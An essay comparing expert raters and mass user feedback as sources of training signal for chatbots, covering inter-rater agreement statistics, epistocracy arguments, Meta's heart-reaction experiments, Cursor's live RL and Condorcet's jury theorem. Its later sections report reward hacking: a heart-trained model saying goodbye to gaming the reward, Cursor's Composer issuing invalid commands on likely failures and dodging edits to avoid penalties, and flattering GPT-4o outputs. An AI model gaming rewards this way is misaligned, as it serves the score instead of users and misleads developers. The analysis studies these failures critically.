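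In 2026, OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to representative health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then reviewed 3,500 replies, comparing the physicians' with those from several models. OpenAI reports that the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians, partly because it was less likely to miss warning signs or fail to ask for more information. By that panel's standards, a model that learned to imitate the physicians' replies would have got worse. Experts may therefore be more useful as judges than as writers.

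### What 74% agreement means

OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors, whom OpenAI did not hire for medical knowledge, agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. The similarity proves little because the tasks were different, but it shows why raw percentages are hard to interpret, since raters who approve most replies will often agree by chance.

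A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the share of items on which two raters agree. Let $p_e$ be the share on which they would agree if each gave out approvals at their usual rate without reading anything. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. OpenAI's report gives no approval rate, so suppose that two clinicians each approve 70% of replies. By chance, they would both approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, which makes $p_e$ 0.58. With 74% agreement, the middle of OpenAI's range,

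$$\kappa = \frac{0.74 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.38.$$

The clinicians would then be 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This result depends heavily on the assumed approval rate. If each clinician approved half the replies, the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. If each approved 85%, kappa would be slightly below zero, meaning their agreement was no better than chance. OpenAI describes its clinicians' reliability as "fair", a label that one common scale gives to kappas between 0.2 and 0.4.

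Researchers use related measures when raters give scores instead of a yes or no. Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and falls below zero when they disagree more than chance would predict. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. An ICC can be low because the raters disagree or because the items are similar in quality.

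### Experts compared with crowds

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. They asked three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers the same kinds of question, such as whether the supporter dismissed the other person's feelings or gave unwanted advice. There were 21 questions across four sets of conversations. The median weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. Kumar and colleagues also give the second figure as 0.20, but the values in their table have a median of 0.33.

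The 0.33 measures how well the crowd matched the experts. It doesn't show that the crowd was inconsistent, because its members could all agree with one another and still score badly. The study shows that the two groups judged differently, but to prefer the experts we also need a reason to think they judged better.

In one conversation, the supporter replied that everybody wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive because it treats a particular person's trouble as something everyone has, but one crowdworker said it validated the person's emotions. At least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive. No two experts disagreed in this way. The crowd also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, perhaps because it gave supporters credit for meaning well.

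But in one of the four datasets, the people who asked for support also rated the replies. On six of nine qualities, the crowd came closer to those ratings than the experts did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated both groups' scores. Another possible explanation is that the experts were judging something different. They may know best whether a reply follows good practice, but they have no special way of knowing whether a stranger felt understood. Developers have reason to care about both, since a model that only made people feel understood could do so through sycophancy.

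Experts don't always agree with one another more than crowdworkers do. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) re-examined SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 2021. Three people with a background in summarisation research and five crowdworkers had rated each summary on four qualities. In the first round, the experts' alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.41, below the crowdworkers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 only after a second round in which the experts corrected their ratings. The crowdworkers got no second round, so we don't know how much their agreement would have improved.

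The experts were better at telling the qualities apart. When Haldar and colleagues compared each rater group's scores for one quality with its scores for another, the average alpha was 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. The crowd came close to giving each summary the same mark for all four qualities. Its ratings for coherence and relevance matched the experts' barely better than chance, with alphas of 0.02 and 0.06. On whether a summary was faithful to its article, agreement was worse than chance, with an alpha of –0.35. Part of that disagreement comes from how the groups used the scale, since the crowd's most common mark was 4 for every quality and the experts gave most summaries very high marks for accuracy.

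The experts also agreed with each other most about accuracy. The average alpha between each expert's ratings and the median of the other two was 0.75 for faithfulness to the article and 0.42 for relevance. Anyone with the article can check whether it supports a statement, but deciding which parts of the article matter requires a view about what readers need.

### Three psychiatrists

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is much less favourable to experts. Four language models each answered 90 invented mental health prompts, producing 360 replies. Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

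The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. Agreement was lowest on whether a reply made the limits of AI clear enough (alpha = –0.203). Jafari and colleagues describe suicidal thoughts and self-harm as the most contested topics, although in their detailed results the psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The psychiatrists disagreed least about replies on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap in average disagreement between suicide and ADHD was about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

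The ICC may make the psychiatrists look more divided than they were. Their average scores were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, so they thought most replies were fairly good, and the ICC is low when replies are similarly good. That doesn't explain their disagreement on the question about AI's limits, where one psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of replies a 2. Of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4 on this question, C gave 163 a 2, which is so consistent that the two must have been applying different rules.

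In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained their rules. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and usually passed it if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether a reply would encourage someone to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat. Expert C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for limits only when the chatbot explicitly said it was an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that the reply did not pretend to be therapy and suggested seeing someone. Both rules on limits are defensible, but averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thinks is the right score.

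The interviews support Jafari and colleagues' claim that the split reflects rival clinical philosophies, but their account of psychiatrist C seems inconsistent. They describe 5 as the best score on every quality, yet they interpret C's high scores on the two harm scales, both above 4.7, as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did. If 5 was the best score, C saw less danger and was not consistently strict.

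Three raters are too few to represent a profession. Only one rater held each philosophy in the study, so we can't separate the school of thought from the individual. The researchers chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches, which may have produced more disagreement than a random sample would. All three had trained in the United States. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so we don't know how often each would have disagreed with themselves. Jafari and colleagues therefore present the study as proof that such disagreement can happen, and don't claim to have measured how common it is.

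### Why the studies differ

Borgohain and Mariathas got a different result from a much larger set of expert ratings, the 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for HealthBench. Each physician decided whether a reply met a particular criterion, usually alongside one colleague, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so few of them were unusually harsh or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement.

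| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Whether a reply was desirable | 71–77% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians | Whether a reply met one criterion | No split in 77.5% of cases |
| Kumar and colleagues | 3 experts | 21 questions about supportive messages | Median weighted kappa 0.58 |
| Haldar and colleagues | 3 summarisation experts | Four qualities of news summaries | Alpha 0.41, then 0.71 after corrections |
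| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight qualities of mental health replies | ICC 0.087–0.295 |

The numbers in the last column use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the studies. Even the HealthBench figure is lower after correcting for chance. The physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance on about 65% of cases. That makes kappa roughly 0.36, close to the estimate for OpenAI's mental health clinicians.

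The wording of the question explains some of the differences. Kumar and colleagues found high agreement where experts could point to something in the text, such as practical advice or a question that explored the person's situation. Agreement was lower on whether a reply communicated understanding. A physician's personal philosophy may also affect a judgment on a narrow criterion less than it would affect a rating of "boundaries" on a five-point scale, which could be why individual physicians mattered so little in HealthBench. But the 2.4% measures only general harshness, so a physician who is strict about emergencies and relaxed about everything else would look average. More than 80% of the variation in verdicts was explained by neither the physician nor the criterion, and differences of that kind could account for much of it.

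Raters also disagree because they lack information. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. The odds did not rise when the uncertainty lay in medicine itself. One of Jafari's psychiatrists had noticed the same problem with imagining a patient: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Developers could reduce this disagreement by giving raters more background, but missing information explained only about 3% of the total disagreement.

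Experts in some fields also agree with each other less. In trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians on major depression had a kappa of just 0.28, even though they had met the patients. Psychiatrists probably wouldn't agree much better about a single chatbot message to somebody they had never met.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model reproduces an expert's judgment better when the expert writes down their standards in more detail. Nine experts in language technology and IT had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for scoring some examples as they did. The researchers then tried several ways of getting a small open model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to predict each expert's scores.

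The best method for each expert predicted the exact score between 23% and 46% of the time. One method edited the model's parameters directly, using a few of the expert's scores and a description of the expert. Adding the expert's stated criteria to the description reduced accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by 13 percentage points in one case, and raised it for only one. Scores were easier to predict for qualities that the model could judge from the proposal itself than for those that depended on outside knowledge or values.

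Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that some may have invented their reasons, since they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. The editing method may also explain the result, because its designers built it to change facts, not styles of judgment. A HealthBench rubric is also far more specific than a general statement about how one judges innovation. So the study doesn't refute rubrics, but it does give developers reason to doubt that a guide captures everything its expert authors know.

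### From knowing to deciding

Even experts who agreed completely might lack the right to decide how a chatbot treats everyone. Philosophers call rule by those who know best epistocracy. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument that a small elite should rule because political questions have true answers, only that elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Many democrats deny that the questions have true answers or that so few people know them.

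In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), David Estlund accepts that if some political outcomes are better than others, some citizens are probably wiser about achieving them. But he objects to inferring that their wisdom entitles them to power, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he writes, "You might be correct", but "what makes you boss?"

Estlund's reason is that people may reasonably doubt who the experts are. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he discusses giving more political power to economists or university graduates. He argues that if a reasonable citizen could doubt their judgment, even mistakenly, their involvement cannot justify a decision to everyone who must live under it. Jafari's three psychiatrists illustrate this problem. A user who hears that "experts" set the rules for conversations about suicide can fairly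 ask which experts, because the chatbot would behave differently depending on who was chosen.

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right to competent decisions from anyone who holds power over them, and that universal suffrage violates that right. He would limit the vote to people with enough political competence. He concedes that this limit seems to break the rule that power must be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, but he considers the limit less unjust than letting incompetent people decide.

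Brennan's argument is persuasive when raters judge facts. A patient who takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice has a strong complaint against a developer who let amateurs check the answer. The argument is weaker where people disagree about what counts as a competent judgment, as Experts A and C did. Estlund's objection does not justify letting the majority decide, because he agrees in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that a majority also bosses people, so its power needs a justification too.

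The objection applies only partly to chatbots. Estlund is concerned with governments, which can force people to obey. A user can ignore a chatbot or try another one, so its developer needs less justification than a legislature does. But OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. Few of them can know whose standards shaped the answers. Experts come closest to being bosses in Estlund's sense when a developer lets them settle a dispute about values.

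A single rating often involves both facts and values. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts and wants to keep talking. Clinicians can help predict what will happen if the chatbot continues the conversation or directs the user to a crisis line. Their forecasts are uncertain. Jafari and colleagues cite a review in which clinical judgment of suicide risk was only slightly better than chance. Even if the forecasts were reliable, somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept to avoid abandoning a person who has nobody else to talk to. Strict limits may protect users who would come to depend on the chatbot but drive away those who can't afford a therapist, and medical training does not settle which group should be left worse off.

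HealthBench's rubrics contain many judgments of this kind. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify its shared criteria as factual, procedural or normative, where normative criteria require a judgment about what is good or appropriate. By majority vote, about 70% were normative. This share is a rough estimate because the models agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.43), but it suggests that physicians who write rubrics are often doing more than checking facts.

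The correct answer can also vary from place to place. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 75,000 criteria, exists partly because HealthBench does not cover guidelines specific to China. A developer who hires physicians from one country, however good they are, may build that country's medical practice and values into a model used elsewhere.

Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical approach before rating, and that developers keep the ratings from different approaches separate and disclose which ones they used. This would stop a developer from presenting an average as the view of the profession. It would also make it easier to notice when one approach has more raters than the reasons for it warrant, which could cause factional distortion. The developer would still have to choose between approaches. For a crisis line, it could pick raters whose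 approach suits the service's purpose. A general chatbot has no such specific purpose, and its developer can't use the psychiatrists' qualifications to decide which of them to follow.

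## The case for mass user feedback

The case for mass user feedback is that users have evidence about a chatbot's answers that nobody else has. People use a general chatbot for many different purposes. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe knows what is in the fridge and, an hour later, whether dinner was good. A hired rater comparing two recipes has to guess, just as OpenAI's contractors had to guess what its customers wanted.

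Users also ask about far more than a hired team could anticipate. In June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, almost three-quarters of them unrelated to work. If users reacted to one message in a thousand, as on Meta's chatbot, they would still supply 2.6 million judgments a day.

Meta found one unforeseen need through live conversations with its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model kept answering in English when people wrote in Hindi. The reward model shared this bias, scoring English answers to Hindi prompts too highly. Meta trained on these failures and collected new comparisons to correct the bias, and the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. Users exposed the problem by writing in their own language, without having to rate anything.

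### The guest and the cook

Aristotle considers a similar dispute in the *Politics*, about whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. The objection is that only physicians can judge a physician, and only people who know geometry can choose a geometer. Aristotle replies that the many may judge better together than a few good men, because some understand one part and some another. Condorcet's theorem later gave this idea a mathematical form. Aristotle also says that in some arts the user is a better judge than the maker, as the owner of a house judges it better than the builder and "the guest will judge better of a feast than the cook."

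A guest can tell that the fish is too salty, but not that it will make everyone ill tomorrow. Aristotle also remarks, earlier in the same book, that most people are bad judges in their own case. A user who asks for a recipe is like the guest, but one who asks whether their business plan is brilliant is closer to a litigant judging their own lawsuit.

Aristotle doubts that his argument holds for every people, and he limits the power it gives the many. He cites the Athenian lawgiver Solon, who let the many elect officials and call them to account but did not let the many hold office individually.

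The American philosopher John Dewey made the modern version of the argument in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), arguing against people who wanted experts to govern. "The man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", he wrote, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Dewey thought that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. Professional raters may lose touch with users' needs in the same way, since they read answers all day without having to act on them.

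But Dewey agreed with critics that majority rule alone is foolish. He valued voting mainly for the discussion that comes before it, which brings people's needs to light, and users who tap a heart have had no such discussion. In a related argument, *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of chatbot feedback features, calls for companies to talk with diverse publics about what language models are for, instead of fitting answers to particular users' preferences.

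### What a complaint is worth

Users sometimes tell a chatbot mid-conversation that it has made a mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much these comments help. In 1,000 real cases, they had a model revise the disputed answer, once with the user's comment and once without it. Another model then judged whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. The comment raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

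This comparison favours the comments, because the judge checked whether the revision addressed a complaint that only one version of the prompt contained. A revision can also satisfy a mistaken complaint. On these real cases, the judge's verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa of 0.24).

A second experiment is more convincing. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 hard questions, mostly in programming and mathematics. One error removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. They knew the right repair in each case. The judge agreed well with the human check (kappa of 0.81). Simulated comments that explained the repair raised the success rate from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen.

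The researchers also tested less informative comments on a smaller set. Telling the models only that an answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised Gemini's success rate by about 3 percentage points and Qwen's by about 10. Comments that explained how to fix the answer raised Gemini's rate by about 9 points and Qwen's by about 32. A developer who collects only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings therefore loses most of the information a dissatisfied user could have given.

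AI judges often fail to recognise the improvement. The researchers took the real cases where only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which revision was better. It chose the fixed one 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users supply information the models lack. If so, a developer can't simply replace users with AI graders. However, the result depends on the same judge that agreed weakly with people.

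Not every comment should change the model for everyone. A person who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference, not pointing out a fault in the recipe. The researchers had a model sort the comments, and it classed 47.9% as useful to everyone who asks the same question. They tested only whether comments could be used to revise single answers, and have not yet shown that training on such comments produces a better model.

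### Why Meta chose hearts

Most product feedback contains much less information than a written complaint. Han and colleagues built their training method around the heart emoji, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a message by pressing and holding it, then choosing the emoji. They wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction, though they admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

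To test the link with satisfaction, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active again 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how many prompts each user sent and how often they asked for images. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

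These effects are small. For someone with an even chance of returning, 8% higher odds means a 52% chance instead of 50%. If the share means hearts per message, an increase of ten percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. The correlation also doesn't show that better answers brought people back, because people who already like the product may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

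The heart did only slightly better than the thumbs-up on this test. Han and colleagues also relied on their own reading of the messages, which suggested that hearts went to encouraging and positive replies. Meta thus chose a signal it already associated with a cheerful tone.

### Predicting the next heart

The researchers trained the reward model on one million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the chatbot's reply. Hearted replies made up 10% of these, about a hundred times their real share. Without this adjustment, a reward model could have been right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart.

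All other replies received the label 0. Some of them were bad, but others had pleased a user who didn't bother to react. The reward model could therefore learn to distinguish hearted replies from the rest, but not good replies from bad ones.

On later conversations, the reward model scored a hearted reply above an unhearted one about 85% of the time. But the two replies came from different conversations, so the model may have succeeded partly by detecting the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts, such as friendly chats, rather than the better answer.

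Han and colleagues addressed this concern with a side experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They split the pairs, kept one answer from each and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained in the usual way. This suggests that ratings of single answers can work, but the experiment didn't test what happens when users give no feedback, because a rater had compared every answer in Anthropic's data with an alternative.

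The next test used ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained directly on hearts. The researchers averaged the reward model's scores for each version on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each average with the change in hearts when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Meta could therefore tell before a release whether a new version was likely to earn more hearts.

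The forecast is impressive, but it shows only that the reward model can predict hearts. The forecast might not hold for a chatbot trained to raise the score, because such training rewards exploiting any flaws in the score.

### Training on hearts

Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward and 0.3 to a safety reward, both based on expert annotators' judgments. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

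| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave about 1,000 hearts per million prompts to the first version, 1,097 to the second and 1,280 to the third. Meta estimated that the true gain over the first version was between about 1% and 19% for the second and between 19% and 37% for the third. These ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

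Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the second version and 16% for the third. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. If these are raw scores, the gap of 0.25 between the first and third versions means that Meta's annotators would prefer the first version's answer to the third's about 56 times in 100, and to the second's about 52 times, so the loss is real but smaller than 16% suggests.

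The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, largely the same areas where people had been giving hearts before. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed.

The increase in goodbyes was unwanted. People often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training on hearts then made the model end conversations. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the 0.3 weight repeatedly said goodbye.

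Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version. But in one of their examples from the version with the 0.1 weight, a user says hello and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The researchers say such replies feel like reward hacking. Lowering the weight seems to have made the problem rarer without removing it.

### What a heart leaves out

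A heart records that a user liked a reply enough, at that moment, to press and hold it. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, although people did give hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't check the reply. They may find out later whether it was right, for example when they sit an exam or file a tax return, but the heart is already in the data by then.

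Users also seldom give hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to correct ones. The researchers tried to filter out these cases with a simple safety classifier, but it helped only slightly, so they left the examples in and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

The argument from users' own experience doesn't apply well to these cases. Aristotle's guest is a good judge of a feast partly because the guest eats it. Someone who asks for help harassing a former partner can judge whether the answer was useful, but the former partner is the one harmed and can't rate the answer.

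### The other two rewards

Defenders of Meta's method can reply that users' hearts were only one of three rewards. The other two, based on annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety, should have limited the effect of the hearts. Meta's results allow a partial test of this reply, because the weights on helpfulness and safety were the same in all three versions.

Helpfulness still fell, and it fell further as the weight on hearts rose. Adding a reward reduces the relative influence of the others, even if their weights stay fixed. With hearts at 0.3, the weights add up to 1.3, so helpfulness's share falls from 70% to 54% and safety's from 30% to 23%. These shares are only a rough guide, since Meta used separate prompts for each reward. But Han and colleagues give the same explanation, that more effort on hearts leaves less for the other goals.

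The evidence on safety is less clear. Violations rose by more than a percentage point in both heart-trained versions, but they were no more common at 0.3 than at 0.1. The researchers give no margin of error, so some of the increase may be chance.

The argument therefore works best for the 0.1 weight, which reduced helpfulness only slightly. But that version's gain was less certain, and it used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule under which hearts would count only if a response already had a high helpfulness score. Annotators would then set the minimum standard, and users would influence the choice among responses that met it.

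### Who reacts and who stays silent

Meta's method learns what people like from the roughly one message in a thousand that receives a heart, which is a problem if those messages aren't typical. Suppose a tenth of messages come from people looking for company, who give hearts to 0.55% of replies, and everyone else gives them to 0.05%. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but people looking for company give 55% of the hearts. Collecting ten times as many hearts would not change that share.

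Written feedback is also uncommon. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contain any. To find out why, they interviewed 16 people. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities, and the other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience using chatbots for complex tasks.

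Users who gave no feedback were often dissatisfied. When an answer was bad, people reworded the request, started a new conversation, tried another chatbot or did the work themselves. Some knew something was wrong but couldn't explain it. Others were too hurried to look closely, and one described checking only the overall structure as "more of a gut check". Inexperienced users commonly gave up, and several hadn't known they could give feedback.

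The sixteen interviews show why it is risky to treat all unrated answers alike, as Meta's reward model did, though they can't show how common each reason for not rating is. The least experienced people may have the most trouble with a chatbot, yet they are the ones who don't know how to complain.

Sharma and colleagues built an interface with six aids that make feedback easier to give. The 20 people who tried both it and ordinary ChatGPT gave more and better feedback with the aids. A more inviting interface could bring in some of the people who now give no feedback, but those who respond would still be volunteers.

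### Estimating how carefully a user chooses

Users also differ in the care they take. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and a user in a hurry may click either one to get on with the conversation. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, accept that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but point out that developers can't supervise them the way they supervise employees. Developers also can't check users' care with test questions that have known answers, because users write their own questions.

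Their solution is to take one answer from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker model, B. Someone who reads carefully should prefer A more often than someone who clicks at random. Let $\mu$ be how often people in general would prefer A's answer on a careful reading, and let $\eta$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Then

$$P(\text{user picks A}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

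If $\mu$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks A 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. A user who picks it 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. The method requires only the record of choices, not the questions or answers.

The developer starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across all users. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. The developer then keeps only the choices of users whose estimated attentiveness is above some threshold. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models in their experiments.

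But the developer needs some outside knowledge of $\mu$. A user who picks A 60% of the time could be half attentive with $\mu$ at 0.7, or fully attentive with $\mu$ at 0.6. Cai and Li suggest asking engineers or language experts to judge a few dozen pairs. With 50 pairs and a true value of 0.7, their estimate of $\mu$ could easily be off by 13 percentage points either way. This also brings back a curated pool, whose judgments set the standard for recognising a careful user.

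Classifying users also requires a fairly long record for each person. When $\mu$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks A an average of 14 times in 20 comparisons, but a random clicker has about a 6% chance of picking A at least that often. Most people may never make enough choices for the developer to classify them with confidence.

A more serious problem is that the simplest version assumes the same $\mu$ for everyone. A user might read every answer closely but prefer the weaker model's short, plain style, and so pick A only 40% of the time. The formula would give this user an attentiveness of zero, and the developer would discard their choices along with the random clicks. Cai and Li propose grouping users or taking their questions into account when this assumption fails. That would help if tastes vary with the subject, but less if two people want different answers to the same question.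 The filter may also miss planted feedback, since the people who plant it may pay close attention.

### How developers use product feedback now

Companies publish little about how they use feedback from users, but the available accounts describe several uses. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help teach its models how to apply its principles, and it relied too heavily on short-term feedback in an update that made the model flattering and that it later withdrew.

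Meta's work on AI characters, published in March 2026, gives users' reactions a smaller part in training than the heart experiment did. Nie and colleagues trained reward models to predict several kinds of user behaviour, including whether a person gave a thumbs-up or continued the conversation. In a small study, predictions of these two signals mostly favoured the same models as the trained annotators did. The researchers still concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

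Researchers had found four biases in user feedback. Users tend to leave a useful clarifying question unrated and reward the final answer, which teaches the reward model to prefer long replies over clarifying questions. They also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between activities such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model can score well by recognising the activity. It may also respond to a user's good mood earlier in the conversation instead of judging the latest reply.

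Meta therefore made trained annotators' preferences the main reward. It used the predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help rank candidate replies, then trained the model to imitate the best ones.

Users still had a large say through their behavior. Meta tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week and measured how regularly and how much they used the characters. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch improved on the one before by both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in the amount of use.

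These tests avoid the problem of the 0.1%, because they count people who never react. They also resemble the limited power Aristotle gave the many, since trained annotators shape the model and ordinary users help decide whether it stays in use. But the users don't know they are voting, and the tests measure only how much they use the product. People may spend more time with an AI character because they enjoy its company or because they find it hard to stop.

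Users can test a model's work more rigorously in programming. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on what programmers do with the model's work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that collects users' responses, turns them into rewards, updates the model and checks it for faults. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. In live tests, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

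Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users but harder to get away with. A simulated test records the higher score, whereas people who need working code will notice the problem. Their examples support the first claim better than the second. At first, Cursor discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff discovered the second problem through monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues don't credit users with finding either one.

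A programmer who keeps an edit usually has better grounds for approval than someone who taps a heart icon. The programmer can run the code and may have to depend on the result, so they can judge well whether it does what they wanted. However, an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in the code for a long time.

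## Which pool resists popular error

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group judges better than its members. His jury theorem applies to a question with one right answer. It assumes that each voter finds that answer with the same probability $p$, and that voters make their mistakes independently. If the number of voters $n$ is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

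$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term in the sum is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right. If three raters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than any one of them. With 101 such raters, the figure rises to about 98%.

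The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is wrong more often than right. If each rater is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 42.5% of the time with three raters, about 16% with 101, and less than 0.1% with 1,001. Raters who guessed between two answers would be right half the time, so something must be pulling a less accurate pool towards the wrong answer, possibly a shared taste for flattery or polish.

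Raters can be good on average and still fail in this way on some questions. Suppose they are right 65% of the time on four-fifths of questions, and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the wrong answer is more flattering. Their average is still 60%. But a majority of 101 raters gets only about 80% of questions right, because it gets almost all of the first group right and almost all of the second group wrong. Adding raters can't raise that figure, and a developer who checked only the pool's average accuracy would not see the problem. A reward model trained on these raters' choices would learn the same mistakes.

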